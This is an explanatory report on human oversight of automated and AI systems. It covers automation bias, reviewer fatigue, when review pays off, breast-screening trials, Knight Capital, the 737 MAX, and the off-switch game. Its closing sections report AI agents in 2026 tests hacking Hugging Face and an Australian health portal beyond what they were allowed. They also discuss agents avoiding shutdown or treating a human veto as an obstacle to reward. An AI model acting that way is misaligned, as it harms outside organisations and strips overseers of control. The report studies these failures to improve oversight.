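Results also depended on the kind of task. Pairs averaged a loss when choosing between fixed options (g = −0.27) and a gain when creating text, images or other content (g = 0.19). The gain could be due to chance, since only 34 results involved creation, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think that creative work lets people supply the idea and leave routine parts to the AI. Only three experiments divided a decision task in advance in a similar way, and their average gain was not significant.

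Randomised trials of newer systems partly fit this picture. Sánchez reports that AI support has raised detection in mammography and colonoscopy, where a doctor can check a marked spot by looking at it. But in a trial of open-ended diagnosis, 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4, an AI model OpenAI released in 2023. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that checking a complete diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, so the physicians could not easily tell when to accept the model's answer. The trial did not test that explanation.

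The negative average in Vaccaro's collection may also reflect how researchers run experiments. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed the same 74 papers and found that the typical study gave people about 30 cases, no practice and no information about whether their answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions that gave people the correct answer after each case. The average g was 0.12 with this feedback and −0.17 without it. The comparison is tentative because neither average was clearly different from zero and no study had assigned feedback at random. The result fits Bainbridge's view that operators learn a process by acting on it and seeing what happens. Many overseers never see the results of their decisions. A triage nurse, for example, may not hear what became of a patient she left at the bottom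 of the list.

### People who oversee AI agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. They summarise their position as "oversight degrades the overseer".

A coding agent might edit files and run programs for an hour, asking its user for permission at various points. At each request, the user has to remember the agent's plan and guess what the next step could break. The agent produces text faster than anyone can read it, and most requests are harmless, so users start approving them by habit. They also do less of the work themselves and gradually lose the knowledge they need to recognise a harmful request. Better agents may make this worse, because they make mistakes less often and take on longer tasks.

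Mitchell and colleagues describe a potential feedback loop that Bainbridge's plants did not have. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on their users' approval. If tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training may produce agents that write more of them, which would make careless approval even easier. Mitchell and colleagues infer this loop from separate findings about flattery and over-reliance.

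Their paper argues for a position and reports no experiment of its own. Reviewers at the software company that He and colleagues studied began approving more changes without comment, but the study did not test whether they had become worse at finding faults. Much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite concerns people who use AI to write or make decisions, and people whose main job is checking may behave differently.

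Some proposed remedies change the software. It could make users record their own view before they see the agent's, or prompt them before a risky step to say what evidence would change their mind. It could also request approval less often by grouping related actions and letting automatic checks handle whatever needs no judgement. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff, and have them regularly do the work without AI. Whoever approves an agent's output should not profit from approving it or have to meet a volume target.

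The most contentious proposals involve monitoring the overseers. An employer could track whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as much, or could plant errors to see who catches them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, that managers could use the data to judge employees, and that staff may learn to satisfy the measure without reviewing any better.

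Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people a document to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise while it is working. That difference is real, but it does not show that people can't learn. Berger and colleagues had case-by-case data for three studies, and found that participants came to side with a better-performing AI only when they received informative signals. Adaptation therefore seems plausible for users who soon see the results of what they approve, but less likely if the damage from a bad approval appears months later.

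Another objection is that better tools and clearer records of an agent's reasoning will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but argue that overseers still need the energy and knowledge to assess an explanation, and that a better interface does not shorten their shifts. The last objection is that overseers will become unnecessary as alignment improves, meaning that AI systems more reliably do what their developers and users intend. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has yet demonstrated such reliability, that existing laws and safety rules depend on overseers, and that training on the approval of inattentive people could make systems less aligned.

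### Which aids improve detection?

Explanations are the aid AI developers offer most often, but they do little by themselves. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Dratsch had suggested showing confidence levels as one safeguard for radiologists, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*. When Berger and colleagues separated the studies by feedback, those with explanations but no feedback showed a clear loss, with an average effect size (g) of −0.31. Those with both averaged 0.30, but that average comes from only 24 results, and the true effect could still be zero. This may be because a fluent explanation makes wrong answers more convincing too, until people have seen enough outcomes to know when to discount it.

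Warnings and training have a poor record of helping people catch AI mistakes. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* summarises work on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed incorrect AI advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The half who received AI suggestions with serious errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained group, so it doesn't show whether the course helped, and no other experiment described here measures the benefit of training directly.

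There is better evidence for making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three designs that force people to think first, including one that required their own decision before showing the AI's. The study's 199 participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than with plain explanations. They also rated the most effective designs lowest, so a company that chooses its software by user satisfaction will tend to remove them.

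People can still defer to a machine after making their own judgement first. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms and then looked at the AI's output. Some changed a rating because the AI pointed out something they had overlooked, which is what an aid should do. But when only their confidence changed, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. Requiring a first judgement also uses up much of the time the machine was supposed to save, so the rural doctor could do it only for the cases where an error would be most harmful.

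Bainbridge warned that planting errors to raise a computer's failure rate artificially would teach operators to distrust it. She cited a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer as well. Mitchell and colleagues want to use planted errors mainly as a test, with a break or retraining for anyone who misses one.

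Experiments on visual search suggest that practice with feedback could help overseers catch more mistakes. People miss far more targets when targets are rare, as weapons are in airport luggage. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007), in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, found that several attempts to correct this failed. Short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback worked, and people kept searching well when targets became rare again. The participants were looking for objects in pictures, not checking an AI's conclusions, so the method still needs to be tested with overseers.

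A hospital could try it by giving the triage nurse ten minutes of old cases at the start of a shift, several of them ranked wrongly, and telling her after each one whether she was right. Using old cases would also be safer than planting errors in the live list, where a real patient might wait too long if nobody caught the mistake.

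## How much human review should a task get?

A task deserves human review when the harm the review prevents outweighs its cost. Practice with feedback might help reviewers catch more errors, but they still wouldn't have time to check every case. A short calculation can help decide which cases a person should check, though it works much better for frequent, moderate errors than for rare disasters.

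### What a review is worth

Suppose a company uses software to approve payments to its suppliers. The software gets a fraction e of the invoices wrong, and each error causes harm H. A reviewer catches a fraction d of the errors, so she prevents an average of e × d × H in harm per invoice.

Her time, plus the delay while an invoice waits for her, costs c. She will also sometimes block a payment that the software was right to approve. If she does this to a fraction f of its correct outputs, and each mistake loses L, the average loss is (1 − e) × f × L. Review therefore pays when

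$$e\,d\,H > c + (1-e)\,f\,L$$

Suppose the software makes an error on 1% of invoices, and each error loses $10,000. The reviewer catches 60% of these errors. She also wrongly blocks 2% of the good payments, which costs $500 each in late fees and lost discounts. Each review costs $20.

| Illustrative case | Harm prevented per review | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|
| Every invoice (e = 1%, d = 0.6) | $60 | $29.90 |
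| Reviewer catches fewer errors (d = 0.2) | $20 | $29.90 |
| Software makes fewer errors (e = 0.1%) | $6 | $29.99 |
| Riskiest tenth of invoices only (e = 7%) | $420 | $29.30 |
| The other nine tenths (e = 0.33%) | $20 | $29.97 |

Review isn't worthwhile if the reviewer catches fewer than about 30% of the errors, as happened with the less experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment, or if the software's error rate is below about 0.5%. Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer, so review could stop being worthwhile at a higher error rate than that.

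The harm from delay is easy to underestimate. While the rural doctor spends 12 minutes checking one patient, another goes home undiagnosed, which is a far greater loss than her salary for that time.

### Choosing the riskiest cases

The company can do better by reviewing only some of its invoices. Suppose it ranks them by risk, and the riskiest tenth contains 70% of the errors. The error rate in that tenth is 7%, and each review costs $29.30 and prevents $420 of harm on average.

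Reviewing all 1,000 invoices gives the company a net gain of $30,100, while reviewing only the riskiest 100 gives $39,070 but lets through 5.8 errors on average instead of 4. By the company's own figures, reviewing fewer invoices is better, although the suppliers or customers affected by the extra 1.8 errors may disagree.

The benefit depends on how well the company ranks its invoices by risk. If it can't tell which ones are likely to be wrong, the "riskiest" tenth will hold only a tenth of the errors, and each review will again prevent just $60 of harm. A score based on the software's own confidence would miss the errors the software makes confidently.

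### The Swedish breast-screening trial

European breast-screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, although very few of the women have cancer. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) cites an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one extra cancer for about every 2,300 second readings.

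The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether software could choose which mammograms should get a second reading. It randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. The software gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those with a score of 10, and one radiologist read the rest.

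The scores separated high-risk examinations from low-risk ones well. In an interim analysis of about 40,000 women in the AI group, Lång and colleagues found that the 7% of examinations rated riskiest contained 208 of the 244 detected cancers (85%). Radiologists found one cancer for every 14 examinations with a score of 10, but one for about every 5,000 with a score of 1 to 7.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports detection and workload for the whole trial. The later counts of interval cancers come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result, before the next round or within two years.

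| MASAI result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

In the MASAI trial, radiologists did 44% less reading and screening found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. But screening can also find cancers that would never have harmed the patient, so a higher detection rate doesn't by itself show a benefit. Reassuringly, the extra cancers were mostly small invasive ones, and there was no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts.

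Interval cancers are a better test because they include those that screening missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to tolerate up to 20% more interval cancers, and the top of the confidence interval, 18% more, is just within that limit. The trial therefore showed that the AI procedure was not much worse than double reading, but not that it was better. Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases". There were 11 fewer interval cancers with AI, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

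Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening caught, did rise significantly, from 73.8% to 80.5%. But every extra cancer found at screening raises sensitivity, including any that would have stayed harmless.

MASAI changed the number of readers, but it also gave the radiologists risk scores and, on the riskier images, marks on suspicious spots. They were told to look at the marks only after reading the image themselves. Those marks may explain many of the extra cancers detected. All the reading took place at one Swedish unit with mostly experienced radiologists and one AI product, so a programme with different staff or software might get different results.

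The software is also better at picking out cancers that people can find than those they miss. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a study using Norwegian data, the version used in MASAI gave the highest risk score to 87% of the cancers found at screening but only 45% of the interval cancers. A newer version showed almost no improvement on interval cancers.

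### Leaving some cases unread

At least one radiologist still read every mammogram in MASAI. Removing the last human reader is a bigger step, and the evidence for it is weaker.

Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) simulated this step in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, using 114,229 past mammograms from one American institution. When they set the software to rule out 75% of the mammograms, the unread ones included 141 cancers that radiologists had caught. A more cautious setting ruled out 36%, which included 30 such cancers.

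Bernstein and colleagues estimate that the cautious setting would cause no net increase in missed cancers. They assume that radiologists with fewer mammograms to read would find 30% of the cancers they had previously missed among the remaining cases. That would be about 39 cancers, more than the 30 lost. If they found only 10%, the programme would miss about 17 more cancers than before. Bernstein and colleagues say the true rate is unknown and present 30% only as an illustration.

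The review rule can also be applied to their data. Among the 85,220 mammograms ruled out at the 75% setting, radiologists had recalled 5,803 women without cancer and the 141 with it. At the illustrative $20 for a reading and $500 for a false alarm, reading these mammograms is worthwhile if catching a cancer at screening is worth more than about $33,000. At the cautious setting, the figure is about $68,000. Many people would put the harm of a delayed cancer diagnosis above both figures, which makes even the cautious setting hard to justify on cost alone. Justifying it would require a shortage of radiologists or better software.

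A Spanish study tested the step in 31,301 women. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes how Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues compared standard double reading with an AI strategy that excluded low-risk examinations from human reading. The AI strategy cut the workload by 64% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000, but it led to 15% more women being recalled for further tests. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the programme values a false alarm, which is L in the rule.

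### Where the average misleads

The rule multiplies probabilities by harms and adds up the results, so it counts 365 errors spread over a year the same as 365 errors in one night. A hospital can cope with one badly ranked patient a day, but not with a faulty update that misranks everybody in the emergency department at once. Such errors are correlated, meaning one cause produces many of them, and they can spread across a country if its hospitals buy the same software.

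Correlated errors also make some apparently wasteful reviews worthwhile. In the invoice example, checking a low-risk invoice costs $10 more than it saves. But suppose an update introduces a new fault in 1% of invoices, and the company checks 50 at random each day. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors would have an 88% chance of finding at least one example within a week. If she recognises that the software caused the error, the company can stop every later payment the fault would have affected. The rule leaves out this benefit because it counts only the error in the invoice under review.

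Averages also assume that later gains can make up for earlier losses, which is false when an error bankrupts a company or kills a patient. A company with a 0.1% chance each month of an error that bankrupts it has about an 11% chance of going bankrupt within ten years. People usually handle this by making H very large, but the answer then depends almost entirely on how large they guess H to be.

A useful first question is whether an action is reversible. A person can often check reversible actions afterwards, or check only a sample of them, but has to check irreversible actions beforehand. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on AI agents, likewise separate reversible actions taken with approval from systems that act directly on the world. They propose letting a system do more only where there is evidence that people can detect its failures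 and recover safely, which they describe as a guide for judgement, not an established law.

A reversible action can still do permanent harm if nobody undoes it in time. A benefits office can restore a payment it stopped by mistake, but by then the claimant may have lost their flat.

The error rate is often unknown. If a company thoroughly checks 300 of its software's outputs and finds no mistakes, it can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 1%. At a 1% error rate, the reviewer in the invoice example would be worth twice what she costs. The company would need to check about 600 outputs without finding a mistake to be equally confident that the rate is below the break-even point of 0.5%, and about 3,000 to be equally confident that it is below 0.1%.

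Results from elsewhere may not show how well an AI system will work locally. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combines studies of how well AI ranks mammograms with cancer above those without it, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The average score was 0.89, but a new screening programme could expect anything from 0.73 to 0.96. The paper therefore advises programmes to test a system locally before relying on that average.

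Adversaries can make a good risk estimate useless. If fraudsters learn that nobody checks invoices below $1,000, they will send invoices for $999. Small invoices had a low error rate only because nobody had a reason to exploit them yet. Random checks help because attackers can't predict them, but the company also has to protect the risk score from anyone who could learn to manipulate it.

Finally, the organisation that pays for review may not be the one harmed by errors. Suppose the $10,000 loss falls on outsiders and the company expects to pay only $1,000 of it in compensation. Review then saves the company $6 per invoice but costs $29.90, so the company will drop the reviewer even though society would be better off keeping her. Zhu and Cai treat the people affected by a system separately from those who delegate work to it, because the people affected may suffer the consequences without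 having agreed to anything. Those people need their own ways to learn of a decision, contest it and obtain a remedy.

Even a fair count of total harm can leave out who bears it. In Bernstein's cautious setting, the radiologists newly found cancers in 39 women, so the total number of missed cancers might fall. But 30 other women with cancer would be worse off because nobody looked at their mammograms.

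### Fixed limits

These problems make it risky to use the average alone to decide whether a person checks a case. The people doing the calculation may not know the error rate, may have a financial interest in a low estimate, or may face someone trying to change the rate. In the invoice example, lowering the assumed error rate from 1% to 0.4% is enough to remove the reviewer, and few managers could use experience to tell those rates apart.

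A fixed limit can work without an estimate of the software's error rate. Suppose a company forbids its software to approve more than 200 payments, or any payment above $10,000, until a person has checked a sample of the last batch. The company can lose at most $2 million between checks, even if every payment is wrong. That ceiling holds whether the errors are independent, correlated or caused by fraud, as long as the software can't get around the limit. The company still has to decide how large a loss it could survive, but it probably knows that better than it knows the error rate.

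Other limits can protect particular people. A hospital could require a doctor's approval before anyone acts on a recommendation to withdraw treatment, however accurate the software is on average. It could also suspend the software for any group of patients, such as pregnant women, if the software's error rate for that group exceeds a maximum set in advance. Without that limit, good results for everyone else could outweigh bad results for a small group.

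Fixed limits will sometimes require a review that catches nothing and delays someone who needed help. They therefore make most sense where harm is irreversible or could spread widely, and where the people at risk have no say. For ordinary, correctable errors, the average outcome is usually a good enough guide to how much review a task needs.

### Is anyone owed a human judge?

Some people would object to using the rule at all for certain decisions, such as whether to imprison someone or take a child away from its parents. They think a person is owed a human judge for these decisions even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. A judge can listen to something the official record leaves out, and can recognize that the usual standard is unfair in this case. She also has to answer for her decision. On this view, a defendant sentenced by software has been wronged even if the sentence is correct.

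But the people harmed by the extra errors have a claim too. Imagine 10,000 bail hearings in which judges would wrongly jail 6% of defendants and software would wrongly jail 4%. Keeping the judges puts 200 more people in jail by mistake. Each of them could fairly ask why they should lose their job or home so that everyone could have a human hearing. Their claim is easy to overlook because nobody can identify them in advance, but that doesn't make it weaker.

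One answer is to let people choose. A patient could choose to have a doctor read her scan, if she accepts a higher risk of a missed tumour and doesn't take the doctor's time from someone sicker. This works less well when a mistake would harm someone else. A father may prefer a human judge in a custody case, but if the judge gets it wrong, his child will live in a dangerous home.

The disagreement also depends on what it means for a machine to be "more accurate". A biopsy can usually confirm whether a patient has cancer, but no later test can show how many years in prison a burglar deserves. Software that agrees closely with past sentences may therefore only be repeating what past judges believed. Bail involves both a factual question, whether a released defendant will return for trial, and a moral one, how much risk justifies jailing him. People can reasonably want someone answerable to them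 to decide the moral question.

A court could let software decide first and offer a human hearing to anyone who objects. The judge would be most useful when she has information the software lacked, and would otherwise risk overruling correct decisions. People who lack the time, money or confidence to appeal would benefit least, so the court would have to make appealing easy.

Some laws already give people a right to human review, but that doesn't settle when they should have it. Where facts can show who was right and the machine is much more accurate, the people who would suffer the extra errors seem to have the stronger claim. The case for a human judge is stronger when the decision is largely about what someone deserves, even if judges make somewhat more mistakes, but the number of extra mistakes still matters. If the gap in the bail example were a tenth of a percentage point, human hearings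 would mean 10 more people wrongly jailed instead of 200, and keeping the judges would be much easier to defend.

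## What lets people stop, correct or undo what a system does?

Overseeing a system helps only if the overseer can still change the outcome. Before the system starts, its owners can limit what it may do and require their approval for its plans. While it runs, they can monitor it, stop it by hand, or have it halt automatically when it reaches a set limit. Afterwards, they can try to undo what it did and use its records to find out what went wrong.

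All of these safeguards slow a system down or make it less useful, so organisations are tempted to do without some of them. Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, had almost none of them working in the part of its system that failed.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight began using new software in the router that sent its orders to stock exchanges. A technician had copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. The eighth still held a trading function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders activated it. The function should have stopped trading once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the shares and never checked whether the function still worked.

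The server therefore kept buying and selling. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the American markets regulator, describes how 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million. It accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

From about 8 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that named the router and the error. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account, but the account collected trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell which was responsible. Their monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

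Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty router. Its technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. The team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers then started running the old function too.

### Permissions and approval

Permissions can block a harmful action before it happens, even if nobody notices the problem. If the software that pays a company's suppliers has no access to the payroll, a bug, a fraudster or a badly worded instruction can't make it pay the wrong salaries.

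*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude model ran a small vending machine. The model repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal* lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. If the payment software had refused any sale below cost, customers could not have bought the cubes at those prices, even if they had persuaded the model to agree. But the same rule would have stopped the model from selling drinks below cost when they were about to expire. Tight permissions block useful exceptions as well as harmful ones, and people who are repeatedly blocked tend to loosen the permissions.

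A limit also has to block further action when it is exceeded. The Knight account that accumulated the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but nothing blocked new orders when the account exceeded it. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning them. At the average rate at which those positions grew, a working limit would have stopped the router in about a second.

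A user can approve an AI agent's whole plan at once, which takes one decision for perhaps an hour of work. But a line such as "update the customer records" may hide a dangerous step, and the agent may depart from the plan. Approving every step would catch more problems, but Mitchell and colleagues fear that users would start clicking "yes" from habit. A sensible compromise is to require approval only for steps that are hard to reverse, such as sending money or deleting the only copy of a file. Even then, an agent that reaches such a step overnight has to wait until someone is awake to approve it.

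Installing new trading code at Knight was a good step to require approval for because it was rare, easy to check and potentially ruinous. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have revealed the missed server and averted the disaster. The check would probably have taken a second technician a few minutes.

### Monitoring and automatic halts

Monitoring prevents harm only if someone acts on it. It takes staff time, and every false alarm makes people a little less likely to respond to the next alarm. Some checks are simple enough to avoid much of both problems. The SEC noted that Knight didn't compare the orders leaving its router with the orders entering it. With 212 orders going in and millions coming out, a person or program could have seen that something was wrong without knowing the cause.

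An automatic halt doesn't have to wait for a person to respond. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the American stock market plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. According to a report American regulators published that September, an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the main stock-index future for five seconds, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed. Five seconds is hardly enough time to work out what is happening, but the pause apparently gave buyers a chance to return.

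That summer, American exchanges began to pause trading in individual shares for five minutes if the price moved by 10% within five minutes. They later replaced this rule with one that keeps trades within a price band and pauses trading if the price stays at its edge. The exchanges set the triggers in advance, so nobody had to decide during a panic whether the situation was bad enough to pause trading.

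Such pauses already existed when Knight's router failed, but they didn't save the firm. They are triggered by changes in a share's price, and Knight's problem was the size of its own positions. The SEC lists only 37 of the 154 affected shares as having moved by more than 10%. Because a halt can respond only to what it tracks, Knight needed one inside the firm that tracked its positions.

Halting a system can also cause harm. On 24 August 2015, a morning of heavy selling, American exchanges paused trading in individual shares and funds more than 1,200 times. Many of the funds held shares that had stopped trading, which made it harder for investors to work out what the funds were worth. Stopping is more dangerous for a system such as an aeroplane, which can't safely halt in flight.

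### The stop switches on the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had software called MCAS, which tilted the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail when a sensor showed that the nose was too high. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. On 29 October 2018, one of them gave false readings on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

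The pilots could stop MCAS with two cockpit switches that cut power to the motor that moved the tail. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, assuming that crews would recognise any malfunction as a known fault with a known remedy. The day before, another crew had met the same problem in the same aircraft. With help from a third pilot who happened to be riding in the cockpit, they used the switches and landed safely.

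Both crews could change what the system did, which Sterz and colleagues call causal power. The crew that crashed lacked the knowledge to use that power in time, and Boeing could have supplied much of that knowledge in a few pages of a manual.

Pilots had heard about MCAS by 10 March 2019, when the software activated wrongly on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The crew used the switches that cut power to the tail's motor, which stopped MCAS from doing more harm but left the tail where MCAS had moved it. By then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail back with the hand wheel, and they apparently restored the power to get help from the motor. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

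Boeing's redesign mostly limited what MCAS can do. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and it can't move the tail further than pilots can counteract with the control column. MCAS therefore gives no help when a sensor fails, which seems a small loss.

### Rollback and records

Rollback means returning a system to an earlier state. It works well for documents and databases. If an agent damages a hundred files, its user can restore them all in a minute. But rollback requires storage, and it removes good changes along with bad ones, so a company that restores yesterday's accounts has to enter today's genuine payments again.

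The earlier state also has to be safe. Knight's staff assumed that the old code was harmless because it had run before the trouble started, but it was the cause. They also had no way to reverse the trades. Other firms had bought those shares from Knight or sold them to it in good faith, so Knight had to get rid of most of its positions at whatever price it could get.

Records help people find the cause of an accident, compensate those it harmed and avoid a repeat, though they can't prevent the first one. They take up storage and may contain private information, and somebody has to read them and ask whether other systems could fail in a similar way. In October 2011, the trading firm Knight Capital lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the real market. The firm changed that system and added an item to a checklist. The SEC criticised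 it for never asking whether its other systems could also send wrong orders.

### The off-switch game

Neither Knight's router nor MCAS resisted being switched off. A more capable system that plans how to reach a goal might, even without anything like a survival instinct, because it can't finish its task if it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2017) works out when a machine would do better by letting a person decide whether to switch it off.

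In their model, a robot is considering an action that has some value U to a person. The robot has only a probability estimate of U. It can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. A person who knows U and chooses well will allow the action when U is positive and stop it when U is negative, so the expected gain from waiting is

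$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0)$$

This is never negative, because the person removes the bad outcomes and keeps the good ones. It is positive whenever the robot's estimate includes both good and bad outcomes.

Suppose an agent has prepared a change to a company's payment system. The agent estimates a 60% chance that the change is worth +10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −12. Acting at once is therefore worth 6 − 4.8 = 1.2 on average. If the agent instead defers to a person who always judges correctly, she allows the change if it is good and blocks it if it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

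Real judges make mistakes. If the person wrongly blocks a good change at rate r, and wrongly allows a bad one at the same rate, deferring is worth

$$0.6 \times 10(1-r) - 0.4 \times 12r = 6 - 10.8r$$

That is more than 1.2 as long as r is below about 0.44, so even a rather poor judge is worth consulting. But the result depends on the kind of mistake the judge makes. Deferring to a tired user who approves every change, good or bad, is worth 1.2, the same as not asking her.

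The agent's confidence matters even more. If it puts the probability of a good outcome at 0.99, acting at once is worth 9.78 and deferring to a perfect judge is worth 9.9. If the person is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time, the agent does better by ignoring her. This is fine if the agent's confidence is justified, but if the true probability is still 0.6, it will bypass a person who would have prevented a great deal of harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore want designers to keep machines uncertain about what people value, although a machine that is too uncertain asks too often to be much use.

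The argument assumes that the robot is trying to produce what the person values and treats her decision as evidence about it. These assumptions often fail in practice. Developers train today's AI agents largely by rewarding them for completing tasks, which isn't the same as training them to produce what a person values. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that training sometimes rewarded models for getting results by methods the company had not intended. If an agent has learned to pursue the reward itself, a person's veto is only an obstacle to getting it.

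Programming errors can also keep the result from holding. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) gives examples in which a mistake in the machine's model of human values removes its reason to obey a shutdown command. The result also requires the person to know as much as the machine about the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the machine has information the person lacks, it can sometimes serve her better by avoiding shutdown, even if she is perfectly rational. For example, an agent that has read a file its user hasn't seen might expect her to stop an action she would want if she had read it.

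Finally, the basic game assumes that waiting causes no loss. In the payment example, if a delay causes a loss of more than 4.8, acting at once is better than consulting even a perfect judge. A company defending its network against an attack may lose that much by waiting.

### The agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta later said their models had also hacked real systems during tests. Published records of two of the OpenAI cases show fairly precisely how long people took to notice.

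| Event | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents first entered | 11 July | 19 June (Australian time) |
| Victim detected it unaided | By 16 July | Never |
| OpenAI identified its agents' role | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Time from entry to being told | 9 days | 83 days |

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, detected the intrusion itself. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face contained the attack without knowing who was responsible. It could protect its own systems, but only OpenAI could switch off the agents behind the attack. OpenAI read about the attack and, on 17 July, contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

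OpenAI's staff had the chance to stop the test before the agents entered Hugging Face's internal systems. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and Axios reports that the staff on call decided the test didn't need to be stopped. In early July, responders rebuilt a service that the agents had misused. This restored a clean environment, but the tests continued to send agents into it, and about two days later the agents reached the internet through the service again.

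Another alert on 19 July finally led OpenAI to stop the active tests. It took longer to shut down the whole family of research models involved. Staff reported that they had finished by 23 July, then found another version and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

OpenAI has since connected its monitoring of agents to a system that pages staff at any hour about the most serious alerts. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. This looks like the most useful of the changes, because staff are now expected to pause an activity when they're unsure about it. On 27 June, they could apparently let the test continue because they weren't convinced it was dangerous. The new rule will interrupt some harmless research, but that seems acceptable.

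OpenAI is also building tools to halt every test of a given type at once and working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers a page. It is clarifying who has the authority to pause or restart tests, and has tightened the limits on its test environments. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That may be true, but the company now knows what to look for, and people can still misjudge a warning, as happened with the alert in June.

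Nobody had a chance to stop the Medicare breach. An agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which is responsible for the country's public health insurance. OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The company discovered the breach about eight weeks later, while searching old records because of the Hugging Face attack. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might otherwise have stayed undiscovered, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

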